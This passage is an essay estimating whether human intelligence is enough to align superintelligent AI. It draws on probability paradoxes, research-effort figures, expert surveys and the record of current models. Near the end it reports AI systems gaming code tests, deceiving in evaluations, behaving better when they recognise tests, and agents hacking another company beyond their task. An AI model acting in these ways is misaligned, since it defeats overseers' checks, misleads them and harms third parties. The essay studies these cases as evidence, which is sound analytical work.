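Suppose somebody ignores pairs and lists three possibilities: humans are far above the critical level, slightly above it, or below it. With no evidence, each gets a probability of 1/3. The evidence rules out the first, which leaves the other two at 50% each. This person has applied the same rule and exclusion as the commenter but gets 50% instead of 9%.

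A common reply to puzzles of this kind is that the rule applies only to certain privileged lists. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, attributes this reply to the economist John Maynard Keynes, among others. For example, one might apply the rule only to the finer of two lists and work out the coarser one from that, which would favour the pairs. Counted over 100 levels, humans are far above C in 45.6% of the pairs, level with it or slightly above it in 4.9%, and below it in 49.5%, so the three possibilities on the short list would be far from equally likely. But one can always make a list finer in some places than in others. If researchers could distinguish many more levels of intelligence near the human one than elsewhere, and counted each as one possibility, the strip along the diagonal might contain a much larger share of the pairs. Eva notes that philosophers have criticised the idea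 of privileged lists extensively and that its details remain problematic.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, rejects the assumption behind all of these figures, that a probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He argues that someone completely ignorant should give the same degree of belief to every outcome that might or might not hold, including outcomes that are parts of others. "H is above C" and "H is above C by no more than 0.05" then deserve the same degree of belief, even though the second is a small part of the first. On this view the coincidence argument fails, because it relies on a narrow strip being less likely than a wide triangle.

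Eva thinks this goes too far. Suppose one ticket wins a million dollars if an unknown quantity is between 1 and 2, and another wins the same prize if it is between 1 and 4. The second ticket wins whenever the first does and in other cases too, so it should be worth at least a little more. Yet someone equally confident in both ranges would not pay a cent to swap the first ticket for the second, which seems irrational. Eva's solution is to let people decline to compare some possibilities. This may be the most honest attitude to the strip and the upper triangle. Neither contains the other, so we can decline to say which is more likely without being committed to the irrational choice in Eva's example.

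The commenter's argument still has some force for anyone who is willing to use probabilities, whatever list they prefer. Suppose someone starts with a probability *k* that human intelligence is enough. Let *x* be the share of *k* that belongs to cases where humans are so far above C that they would have solved alignment already. Removing those cases gives a new probability of

*k*(1 − *x*) / (1 − *kx*).

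This cannot exceed *k*, because the exclusion removes only successes. How far it falls depends on *x*. Indifference over pairs with *m* = 0.05 is equivalent to *k* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.9, which gives 9%. The list of three possibilities is equivalent to *k* = 0.67 and *x* = 0.5, which gives 50%. Someone who starts at 50% but thinks that only a tenth of the successful cases would have led to a solution by now ends up at 47%.

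The formula needs an estimate of how likely it is that humans would have worked out how to align a superintelligent AI by now, if they are able to do it. It doesn't use a scale of intelligence or pairs. Someone who thinks humans would very likely have succeeded by now should take the absence of a solution as strong evidence that they are not intelligent enough. Someone who thinks that even able people would need several more decades should hardly change their mind.

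## How the choice of scale changes the result

The calculations over pairs used a scale from 0 to 1 and assigned equal probability to intervals of equal length. Nobody has said what that scale measures. This matters because the principle of indifference can give different answers when people describe the same unknown in different units.

In *The Cube Factory Paradox*, Reiff (2025) quotes the best-known example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's book *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want to know how likely a cube is to have an edge of at most 1 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a 1 cm cube has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the largest cube has a volume of 8, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer lengths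 to volumes.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had found the same problem in geometry a century earlier. He drew an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than the triangle's side. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel sets out three answers. The chance is 1/3 if we evenly spread the chord's angle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if its midpoint over the area of the circle.

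Anyone can measure a cube's length or volume, but intelligence has no agreed unit. IQ only ranks people, and nobody has found that the steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 contain equal amounts of ability. An IQ of zero wouldn't mean no intelligence, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. Above the human range, there are no people to rank. A brain emulation running a thousand times faster than a person might count as a thousand times as intelligent or only slightly more intelligent, depending on how much weight the scale gives to speed.

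### What survives a change of scale

Before we consider any evidence, the chance that humans are intelligent enough is 50% on any scale. If H and C are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be higher. Replacing every level with its square or logarithm changes the distances between levels but not their order. The chance is still 50% if we assign equal probabilities on the new scale instead.

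The figure after the exclusion is different, because the exclusion concerns how far H exceeds C. Take the rule that humans have at most twice the intelligence required, since otherwise they would have solved alignment already. On a scale that starts at zero, draw the same square as before, with H along the bottom and C up the side. The rule removes every pair in which C is less than half of H. These pairs form a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 1/2, so its area is 1/4. Humans were intelligent enough in half of the square, and a quarter of the square is left of that half, so

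P(C ≤ H | not excluded) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

If the logarithm of intelligence is instead equally likely to be anywhere in its range, every tenfold increase (an order of magnitude) gets the same probability. A doubling on this scale is always about 0.30 of an order of magnitude. If the scale covers three orders of magnitude, the exclusion margin *m* is 0.30 / 3, or about 0.10, and the earlier formula for pairs gives 16%. If it covers six, *m* is 0.05 and the result is 9%.

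The table applies the same rule on five scales.

| What is equally likely to be anywhere in its range | Before exclusion | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The cube of intelligence | 50% | 47% |
| Intelligence, from zero | 50% | 33% |
| The square root of intelligence | 50% | 23% |
| Its logarithm, over three orders of magnitude | 50% | 16% |
| Its logarithm, over six orders of magnitude | 50% | 9% |

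The figures differ because the scale determines how often two random levels are close together. On the linear scale, H and C are within a factor of two in half of all pairs. On the logarithmic scale of six orders of magnitude, that happens in only 10% of pairs, so few successes remain once the rule removes the cases where humans are far ahead. With still higher powers or longer logarithmic scales, we could get any figure between 0 and 50%.

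Changing the scale has a different effect if we think we know where humans are on it. Suppose H is a tenth of the maximum and only C is unknown. On the linear scale, the chance that humans are intelligent enough is 10%, and the rule cuts it to 5%. On a logarithmic scale from a thousandth of the maximum to the maximum, H is two-thirds of the way up, so the chance is 67%, and the rule cuts it to 23%.

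Moving from a linear to a logarithmic scale makes the result more pessimistic for pairs (from 33% to 16%) but more optimistic for this fixed position of H (from 5% to 23%), so neither scale is more cautious in general. People who quote a single figure for the critical-threshold argument have in effect chosen a scale for intelligence, usually without saying so.

However, the exclusion removes only successes, so someone who accepts the 50% for pairs can conclude that the chance is at most 50% after taking the evidence into account, whatever the unit. This conclusion is much weaker than "a rather fortunate coincidence", but it doesn't require measuring intelligence.

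### Whether H and C can be treated alike

The 50% depends on treating H and C as exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave every probability the same. They don't have to be independent. But they are very different, since evolution produced H, whereas C depends on a technical problem.

A difference in origin between H and C matters only if it gives us a reason to expect one to be higher. The evolutionary argument gives such a reason because it ties H, but not C, to the technology level, which may be low on a scale that includes every possible mind. But only species able to build AI face the alignment problem, which makes very low values of H less likely.

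C might also rise with the power of the AI that people are trying to align, and the definition of a superintelligent AI doesn't specify how far it outperforms humans. If builders can align a system up to twice as intelligent as themselves, human researchers could align an AI at 1.5 times their level but not one at ten times, and C would be different for each. If each aligned AI could help align the next, four doublings would get past ten times the human level. With a 90% chance of success at each doubling, the chance that all four succeed is 66%. Whether H is at least C depends on which AI the builders have to align first and what it could do for them afterwards.

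If H and C are not exchangeable, even the probability before exclusion depends on the scale. Suppose we are sure that humans are no higher than half the maximum but know nothing about C. On the linear scale, H is then a quarter of the way up on average, and the chance that humans are intelligent enough is 25%. On the logarithmic scale of three orders of magnitude, the top half of the linear scale takes up only a tenth of the length, so H is 45% of the way up on average and the chance is 45%. The chance stays at 50% when the scale changes only if we have no view about which of H and C is likely to be higher.

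We could try to choose the scale by asking which quantity came first in the chain of causes. Whoever built the cube factory probably chose a particular size of box, so we might spread probability evenly over whatever quantity the designer was choosing. This helps somewhat with H, since evolution changed genes and brains and we could look for a scale that reflects those changes, but it doesn't help with C, because no process picked the difficulty of alignment from a range of possible difficulties.

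### Jaynes and invariance

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) agrees that it is dangerous to guess which events are equally likely. He argues that the principle of indifference should apply to problems rather than events. If two people face problems that look exactly the same to them, they should assign the same probabilities, and anything the question leaves unspecified should not affect the answer.

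Bertrand doesn't specify the size or position of the circle, so Jaynes requires an answer that works for circles of any size in any position. If we spread the angles evenly for one circle, they can't also be even for a smaller circle inside it, which rules out 1/3. Spreading the midpoints evenly over the area passes that test but fails when the circle moves slightly, which rules out 1/4 and leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then stood over a five-inch circle on the floor and tossed broom straws at it. The lengths of the chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

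Shackel objects that Jaynes replaced Bertrand's problem with a narrower one. Bertrand asked about a random chord without specifying how to draw it, whereas Jaynes considered chords made by straws falling from a distance. With another procedure, the same symmetries can yield another answer. The experiment shows that Jaynes was right about straws, but we can't run a similar experiment for alignment because we have no way to sample its possible difficulties and count the results.

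We can still apply his method to intelligence. If intelligence has a true zero and we lack only the unit, the probabilities should stay the same when we change the unit. Every doubling must then get the same probability, which means spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale. Jaynes used this argument for quantities such as lengths of time, but Norton doubts it. Someone who measures in minutes and someone who measures in seconds both know that the number of seconds will be sixty times the number of minutes, so they aren't in quite the same state of knowledge.

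A logarithmic scale also needs a lower and an upper limit. Without them, infinitely many doublings would have equal probability, and the probabilities couldn't add up to 1. The method doesn't specify these limits, and the choice of limits accounts for the whole difference between 16% and 9% in the table.

If we know only the order of the levels, the method's requirement is too strong, because the probabilities would have to stay the same under every relabelling that keeps the order. One such relabelling moves the level 0.1 to 0.9, so the stretch from 0 to 0.1 would need the same probability as the stretch from 0 to 0.9. The stretch between 0.1 and 0.9 would then have zero probability. The same goes for any other two levels, so no probability can lie inside the scale. Norton proves a similar result using just two well-chosen relabellings that turn the scale upside down. Jaynes himself admitted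 that some problems leave so much unspecified that no solution can satisfy all the requirements.

His example was a puzzle about a mixture of water and wine, and a version that Norton uses fits H and C well. Suppose we know that neither H nor C is more than twice the other. The ratio H/C then lies between 1/2 and 2, and humans are intelligent enough if it is at least 1. That covers two-thirds of the range, so someone who is indifferent over H/C gives humans a two-thirds chance of being intelligent enough. Someone who is indifferent over C/H has the same range, but humans are now intelligent enough if the ratio is at most 1, which gives them only a one-third chance. Both people know the same facts, and their answers differ only because they chose different ratios.

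A symmetry does help here. If we have no reason to treat H and C differently, swapping them should change nothing, which rules out both of these even spreads. The usual replacement makes the logarithm of the ratio equally likely to be anywhere in its range. This gives 1/2, as does any other distribution that treats the two ratios alike. Jaynes's approach therefore supports the 50% before the exclusion if we accept that H and C are exchangeable. It gives no reason to prefer any of the figures after the exclusion unless we also have a unit and two endpoints for the scale.

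### White and Novack in defence of indifference

The philosopher Roger White has argued that someone who knows nothing about whether a claim is true should give it a probability of exactly 1/2. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a blog post, presents his argument as a game with a fair coin. Somebody who knows whether a claim is true writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so the claim is true if and only if the coin landed heads.

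Before the toss, heads had a probability of 1/2. A person with no idea whether the claim is true seems to learn nothing about heads from seeing the claim face up, so heads should stay at 1/2 and the claim should have the same probability. Someone who had refused to give the claim a probability would have to either become equally vague about a fair coin or suddenly become precise about the claim, and neither looks reasonable.

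For somebody who has no evidence either way, the argument supports a 50% probability that human intelligence is enough to align an AI. But if that person also has no evidence about whether humans exceed the critical level by less than a factor of two, the argument supports 50% for that claim too. Both probabilities can be 50% only if humans have no chance of exceeding the level by a factor of two or more. A defender of indifference has to say which of these claims we have no evidence about.

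White responds to the factory paradoxes by arguing that our evidence can't be balanced in all the ways they assume. Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, explains this with square plates whose sides are at most 2 inches. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side below 1 inch than above it, and no more reason to expect an area below 1 square inch than one between 1 and 2. But a side below 1 inch means an area below 1 square inch, and a side above 1 inch means an area between 1 and 4. It follows that we have no more reason to expect an area between 1 and 4 than one between 1 and 2. That is absurd, because the larger range contains the smaller one. White concludes that our evidence isn't balanced in at least one of the two original comparisons.

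Novack also defends the principle, but he thinks White gives up too much, because if a tie is missing, our reasons must favour one possibility over another even though we know nothing that bears on the question. Novack instead denies that ties always carry over from one pair to the next. He uses Branden Fitelson's example of a witness who glimpsed a getaway car and is shown colour samples in pairs by the police. The witness can't tell neighbouring samples apart, and so has no more reason to pick one than the other, but the samples at the two ends of the series look quite different.

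White's defence implies that the linear and logarithmic scales can't both be neutral but doesn't identify which one isn't, so it leaves the critical-threshold argument without a figure. Novack's defence lets us keep both scales, but it doesn't support the calculation. For him, being balanced between two possibilities need not mean giving them equal numbers, and it can be no more than "an epistemic shrug". Calculating an area requires treating thousands of small balanced cases as equal quantities and adding them up, so someone with only that attitude to each pair of H and C can't derive 9% or 33%.

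Williamson (2018) argues that people should follow indifference if they want to minimise their worst-case expected loss. But they still have to start from a list of outcomes, and someone who lists equal steps of intelligence will protect themselves against different mistakes from someone who lists equal steps of its logarithm.

### Norton's objection and ranges of probability

Norton argues that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. He imagines a person waiting for a coded message about "land" and "sea" who learns that the sender is using a different codebook, in which every code means the opposite of what it did before. A person with no idea what the message will be should be just as confident in each code's new meaning as in its old one. So "sea" and "not sea" deserve the same degree of belief, and so do "land and sea" and its opposite. Norton also requires that a claim must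 have at least as much support as any more specific claim that implies it. He concludes that every claim that might be true or false deserves the same degree of belief.

For someone completely ignorant of H and C, this rules out all the percentages in the table, including the 50%. But the critical-threshold argument starts from some knowledge. We know roughly how much people have worked on alignment, that they haven't solved it, and a good deal about what humans have built. Norton's objection is strong against anyone who claims to derive a number from ignorance alone, but much weaker against someone who uses these facts to judge which numbers are reasonable.

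A less drastic response is to use a range of probabilities. Instead of choosing one scale, we could keep every scale in the table and report that the chance after the exclusion is between 9% and 47%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* introduces this approach, which supporters regard as a natural way to overcome some problems with precise probabilities. Eva notes that some philosophers have used it to try to rescue the principle of indifference.

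If people widen the range to include every set of probabilities that their evidence permits, they may be unable to learn anything. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this problem, in which evidence fails to move an imprecise belief. The earlier formula *k*(1 − *x*) / (1 − *kx*) shows how it happens. When *x* (the share of successes removed) is 0.9, a starting probability *k* of 0.5 falls to 9%, but 0.99 falls only to 91% and 0.999 only to 99%. A starting range that covers everything between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't change.

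If the person rules out extreme starting values and keeps *k* between 0.2 and 0.8, the range afterwards is 2% to 29%. They have now learned something from the evidence, but only because they were willing to call some starting values unreasonable. A range can fairly represent disagreement about the unit of intelligence, but people still need some other basis for deciding which scales and starting values belong in it.

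### Cotton-Barratt and the amount of work required

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt avoids the unit of intelligence altogether and measures difficulty by the resources needed to solve a problem. He also assumes a critical threshold, but it is an amount of work. The problem stays entirely unsolved until people have done that much work, which solves it completely. He has one-off research problems in mind, such as writing down a concrete description of human values.

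His model is for cases where people don't know even the order of magnitude of the difficulty. He suggests a rough test for this, which is that no range from some amount to ten times that amount has more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. He then treats the logarithm of the difficulty as equally likely to be anywhere between two limits. If *x* is the least work that could plausibly be enough and *y* is the most that could plausibly be needed, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

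log(*z* / *x*) / log(*y* / *x*).

Every doubling of the total researcher-years then adds the same chance of success. Suppose that aligning an AI takes human researchers between 100 and a million researcher-years. The chance that 10,000 are enough is log(100) / log(10,000), or 50%.

If people have already spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, the lower limit on the difficulty rises to 1,000, and the chance that a total of 10,000 will be enough falls to log(10) / log(1,000), or 33%. The chance of a solution in the next researcher-year is about 1 in 6,900. Cotton-Barratt warns that such figures for the next unit of work can be misleading, because people often know enough about a problem to see that they won't solve it today.

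The choice of scale still changes the result. If every amount between 100 and a million researcher-years were equally likely, the chance that 10,000 are enough would be 1% before any work, rather than the 50% that the logarithmic scale gives. But there is now a reason to reject the linear scale. It puts 90% of the probability between 100,000 and a million, and someone that confident does know the order of magnitude. The logarithmic scale puts 25% in each tenfold range, which passes his 30% test. If it covered only three orders of magnitude, it would put 33% in each and narrowly fail.

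The upper limit, *y*, is a guess, but a wrong guess has a limited effect on the result. After 1,000 researcher-years of failure, the chance that a total of 10,000 will be enough is 50% if *y* is 100,000, 33% if it is a million, and 17% if it is a billion. Cotton-Barratt also mentions the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. In it, the chance of success from one more unit of work is a constant divided by the work done so far. He credits the idea to Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who had proposed it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. Mennen also wrote the 2016 post on brain emulation. The Pareto distribution requires a guess about the constant instead of *y*. The constant is harder to guess by introspection, and Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have already solved.

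Both versions assume that the problem is solvable. When a reader asked about problems that might be impossible, Cotton-Barratt replied that one can estimate the chance that a solution exists and multiply by it. For human researchers, a hard threshold above H is an impossibility of this kind. Suppose we start with an 80% chance that there is no such threshold. If there isn't, the first 1,000 researcher-years had a 75% chance of failing, and if there is, they were certain to fail. Their failure therefore lowers the 80% to

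(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2) = 75%.

The chance that a total of 10,000 researcher-years will be enough is then 75% of 33%, or 25%.

This calculation is closer to what the critical-threshold argument requires than any of the calculations with pairs, because people can count researcher-years and doubling their number has a clear meaning. The 80% and the two limits are still not based on measurements, but evidence can bear on all three. If researchers keep solving parts of the problem, a hard threshold becomes less likely, and the kind of difficulty they run into may show whether more of the same work would help.

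## What the research record says about the remaining possibilities

The sharp exclusion is too strict. It removes every case in which humans are far above the critical level C and leaves the other cases untouched, but very able people can fail for years at a problem they will eventually solve. Bayesian updating allows for this. We multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of what has actually happened if that possibility is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

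### Updating on the years without a solution

Suppose, as before, that humans are far above C, just above it or below it, and give each possibility a prior of 1/3. Suppose also that researchers working at full effort have a 20% chance per year of solving alignment in the first case, 2% in the second and none in the third. The chance that the problem is still unsolved after *t* years is then 0.8^*t*, 0.98^*t* or 1, respectively.

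After twenty years these chances are 0.012, 0.668 and 1, which add up to 1.68. The probability that humans are below C is therefore 1 / 1.68, or 60%. The table compares this with the result after two years.

| | Before any work | After 2 years of full effort | After 20 years of full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are far above C | 33% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Humans are just above C | 33% | 37% | 40% |
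| Humans are below C | 33% | 38% | 60% |
| Human intelligence is enough | 67% | 62% | 40% |
| A solution comes in the next 20 years of full effort | 44% | 37% | 14% |

Twenty years of failure almost rule out humans being far above C. They are much weaker evidence about whether humans are just above C or below it, because humans just above C would still have a two-in-three chance of failing for twenty years. On these assumptions, the probability that human intelligence is enough would fall to 10% only after about 109 years of failure at full effort.

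The yearly chances are invented, but the comparison between the columns doesn't depend much on their exact values. Someone who believes the field has been working at full effort for twenty years should be much more pessimistic than someone who believes it has barely started.

### How much effort people have made

According to a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 300 people worked full-time on alignment research, compared with at least 100,000 working on machine learning. OpenAI had about seven people, out of roughly 400 employees, on its team for aligning more capable systems. A LessWrong commenter estimated that the number of people working on alignment had grown about a hundredfold.

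If that growth took the ten years up to 2023 and was steady, the field started with three people, and the total work comes to

(300 − 3) × 10 / ln(100) ≈ 645 researcher-years.

A field of 300 would do that much in a little over two years. The figure is this low because the field grew fast and did most of its work near the end. Counting ten more years before 2013, with three people working, would add only 30 researcher-years. If the field has not shrunk since 2023, it has added at least 900 more researcher-years. The total is then about five years of work by 300 people, and the probability that human intelligence is enough is 55%.

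The funding has been small too. Another commenter guessed that total spending on technical and policy work in the past twenty years is less than one year's budget of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which is about €1.2 billion. If so, the average was under €60 million a year.

But 300 people may be far too few to count as full effort. The essay noted that 30,000 people attended a single machine learning conference in 2021. A field of that size would do 1,545 researcher-years of work in less than three weeks. If the 20% and 2% describe a year's work by 30,000 people, the record so far is almost no evidence, and the probability stays at about two-thirds. The essay also argued that the record shows almost nothing, because the effort spent on alignment would not have been enough even to build GPT-4, let alone align a superintelligence.

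That is a fair point, but it limits what optimists can claim. If people were so far above C that a few hundred of them had a one in five chance each year of solving alignment, they would probably have done it by now. Anyone still optimistic has to believe that humans can solve alignment but that it needs a much larger effort.

Headcounts may also overstate how much relevant work has been done. In another forum post, *A central AI alignment problem*, the writer says they don't believe alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. They are pessimistic mainly because almost nobody seems to be working on the most central technical challenges, such as how to aim a very capable AI at any chosen goal. If only a tenth of the field's work has been relevant, five years of full effort amount to only six months, and the failure so far is again very weak evidence.

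In the LessWrong discussion that mentioned the hundredfold growth, participants considered how the field would do if it had a hundred years. One doubted that the past decade had produced a clear 10% of the work needed, and guessed a 25% chance of success in a century. That is about 0.3% a year, which is closer to "below C" than to the 2% in the table. Another thought the progress was good for such a small field and would have felt optimistic given a hundred years. The advances this person listed included a better account of how a limited mind can generalise from old data to new, and some understanding of the algorithms that neural networks learn. Both liked the idea of enhancing human intelligence first if there were time.

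A third participant objected that humanity had not yet made even a half-serious attempt. This person thought rapid progress on deep problems usually takes large groups, or a genius whom perhaps six people now alive could match, and alignment had attracted neither. Someone replied that understanding minds thoroughly would be much harder than anything people have done so far, and that the problem might need hundreds of such geniuses, so no group anyone could assemble today would solve it. That person admitted that "hundreds" was made up, but the reply is one of the few explicit statements that H is below C from someone discussing the research itself.

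### Whether only time and attention are missing

In the 2016 thread, Alex Mennen said that people mostly lack time and attention. The headcounts support this view, at least for attention to alignment. But he based it on the record of human inventions, which includes only problems that people solved.

A fairer test would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew which problems people could solve. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one, despite much attention from very able people. That is one success in roughly 150 problem-years, or about 0.7% a year for each problem.

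This sample is biased in the opposite direction, since the institute chose problems that mathematicians had already failed to solve for decades. Alignment fits neither list well. People took it up because of what would happen if they failed, before many had tried to solve it. Its difficulty could be typical of inventions, of prize problems, or of neither.

AI systems have begun to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions. Some of these results may support Mennen. If a solution combines known methods in a way that specialists find easy to follow, perhaps nobody had spent enough time on the problem, and an AI system can make up for that by trying thousands of approaches. If the solution depends on an idea that people would never have had, the problem was beyond them even though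 they can check the answer. The two cases are hard to tell apart afterwards, because a proof that took great ability to find may be simple to read.

Experts also disagree about how hard the famous problems are for machines. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Mathematicians know exactly what a solution to one of these problems would have to prove. If well-informed people differ this much about such precisely stated problems, nobody should expect to estimate C accurately by looking at the alignment problem.

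### Expert views of difficulty

The best-known survey on this question, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 57% said alignment was harder than other problems in AI (36% "harder" and 21% "much harder"). This doesn't show that C is above H, because people had already solved many of those other problems, and alignment could be much harder than them and still be within human ability.

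In the same survey, 41% called alignment a very important problem. *AI Impacts Survey*, a LessWrong commentary, calls it crazy not to rank alignment among the field's most important problems. The discussion there includes the maxim that what makes a problem important is "that you have a reasonable attack". Some researchers may therefore have rated alignment lower because they saw no way to approach it, which would be a judgement about its difficulty.

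AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, published another round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance of future AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The average was 18.3%.

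Such figures put a rough limit on how likely someone can consistently think it is that H is below C. If it is, any superintelligence that unenhanced people build will almost certainly be misaligned. Let *g* be the chance that they build one, and *f* the chance that a misaligned superintelligence causes a catastrophe of this kind. If these chances are the same whether or not H is below C, the total risk must be at least

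P(H below C) × *g* × *f*.

If *g* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.5, someone who puts the total risk at 10% can assign a probability of at most 0.10 / 0.35, or 29%, to H being below C. Someone who puts the risk at 18.3% can assign up to 52%. People who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks tend to give higher estimates of the risk. In a February 2026 survey answered by 59 of them, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, which would allow up to 71%. That question covered all causes, and people who work on these risks are more likely than others to think them serious.

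These limits show only which beliefs fit together, and the survey answers are fragile. Portfolio reports a median date of 2042 when the question was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when it was about automating every occupation. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

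Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown" in March 2023 and wrote that people widely underestimated our ability to solve it. The remark appears in the reference list of *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). It is about as clear a claim that human intelligence is enough as anyone has made, but it includes no argument.

In an interview the same year, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that people alive today might not be able to solve the problem. But he thought they could avoid having to solve it, because aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier. On this view, H can be too low to align a distant superintelligence directly but still high enough for the first step of aligning the next generation of models.

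Leike had become more confident by January 2026, while leading alignment research at Anthropic. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Two months earlier, his colleague Evan Hubinger had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he said researchers did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one. He later said the risk from the models then available was low.

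Leike and Hubinger disagree less than they seem to. Both think today's models are in fairly good shape, and both expect the hard part to begin when models become more capable than the people overseeing them. Leike's claim is about what people can do and Hubinger's is about what they have done so far, so both are right if human intelligence is enough but researchers have no plan.

Other pessimistic forecasts need the same care. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, one of the most respected alignment researchers, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A near deadline could produce that risk even if H is far above C. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thinks safe and aligned AI is possible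 but that companies won't build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. None of these statements requires H to be below C, and Greenblatt's would be hard to defend if H were probably below C.

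Some experts doubt current methods more than they doubt researchers' ability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected judgements from 272 experts over several rounds, includes an AI-generated summary of their comments on systems that pursue their own goals. Several doubted that current practical approaches were sufficient, and one noted that there was "no unified theory" of how such goals emerge. We would expect such a theory to be missing whether the field is young or has reached its limit.

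### What current models show

Some researchers find current models reassuring. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. He told Transformer that models now understand human values fairly innately. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

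Hubinger also thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. He said it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, or those of a median human. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, similarly reports that more capable models have been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. But it adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes, and that developers have not fully solved problems such as making models resist deliberate attacks.

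There have also been serious failures. Leike lists several from the first models that developers trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited flaws in the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. The Los Angeles Times recounts how, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that had noted the attack was outside its intended task but continued anyway, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it". The agent had the relevant information about what people wanted, so a better understanding of human wishes would not have prevented the attack.

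Suppose a developer shelves the release of a new model because internal tests show that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Developers hope to learn from weaker systems in this way, by finding faults before release. But the tests don't show whether the developer knows how to remove the fault or has found only the most visible part of it.

Success with today's models is limited evidence about superintelligence, mainly because people can still check much of what these models do. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode", and Greenblatt told Transformer that many methods start to fail once models are very superhuman. Such a model might propose a design for a new AI in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, using ideas that no researcher understands, and say the design is safe. Feedback from human raters wouldn't help much, because they couldn't tell a good answer from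 a convincing bad one. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Großmann cites a study in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

A writer on LessWrong disputes the claim that current models have taught us little about the difficult parts of alignment. Some earlier pessimists expected artificial intelligence to ruthlessly optimise for a single goal, but today's systems look more like people, or like many different people. That failed prediction should reduce confidence in the theory behind it. The writer expects training for long, goal-directed tasks to push models somewhat towards ruthless optimisation, but not far enough to outweigh what they learned from human text. This is reasonable evidence that one route to disaster is less likely than it seemed, but it doesn't show how a system behaves when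 nobody can judge its work.

Failure is also limited evidence. Companies work quickly and under competition, so an unsafe model may reflect a lack of time rather than ability. Some failures are also deliberate. Researchers create misaligned models to study them, and call these "model organisms", after species such as fruit flies that biologists study. Producing one shows that misalignment is possible, but not how often it would arise by accident.

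Suppose researchers would succeed in aligning today's models 90% of the time if human intelligence is enough to align a superintelligence, and 60% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out 62% confident that it is enough should rise to 71% after a success and fall to 29% after a failure. In general, failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing one. The record with current models is somewhere between success and failure, and people who read it as a success have less reason to change their minds than people who read it as a failure.

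Hubinger thinks that if solving alignment only requires developers to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, the problem is trivial or about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and people are well able to solve it. It is unclear whether the faults that matter in more capable systems will be as easy to detect. If a model hid a fault from its developers, the fault would not appear in the research record until it did damage.

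### Whether any level of intelligence is enough

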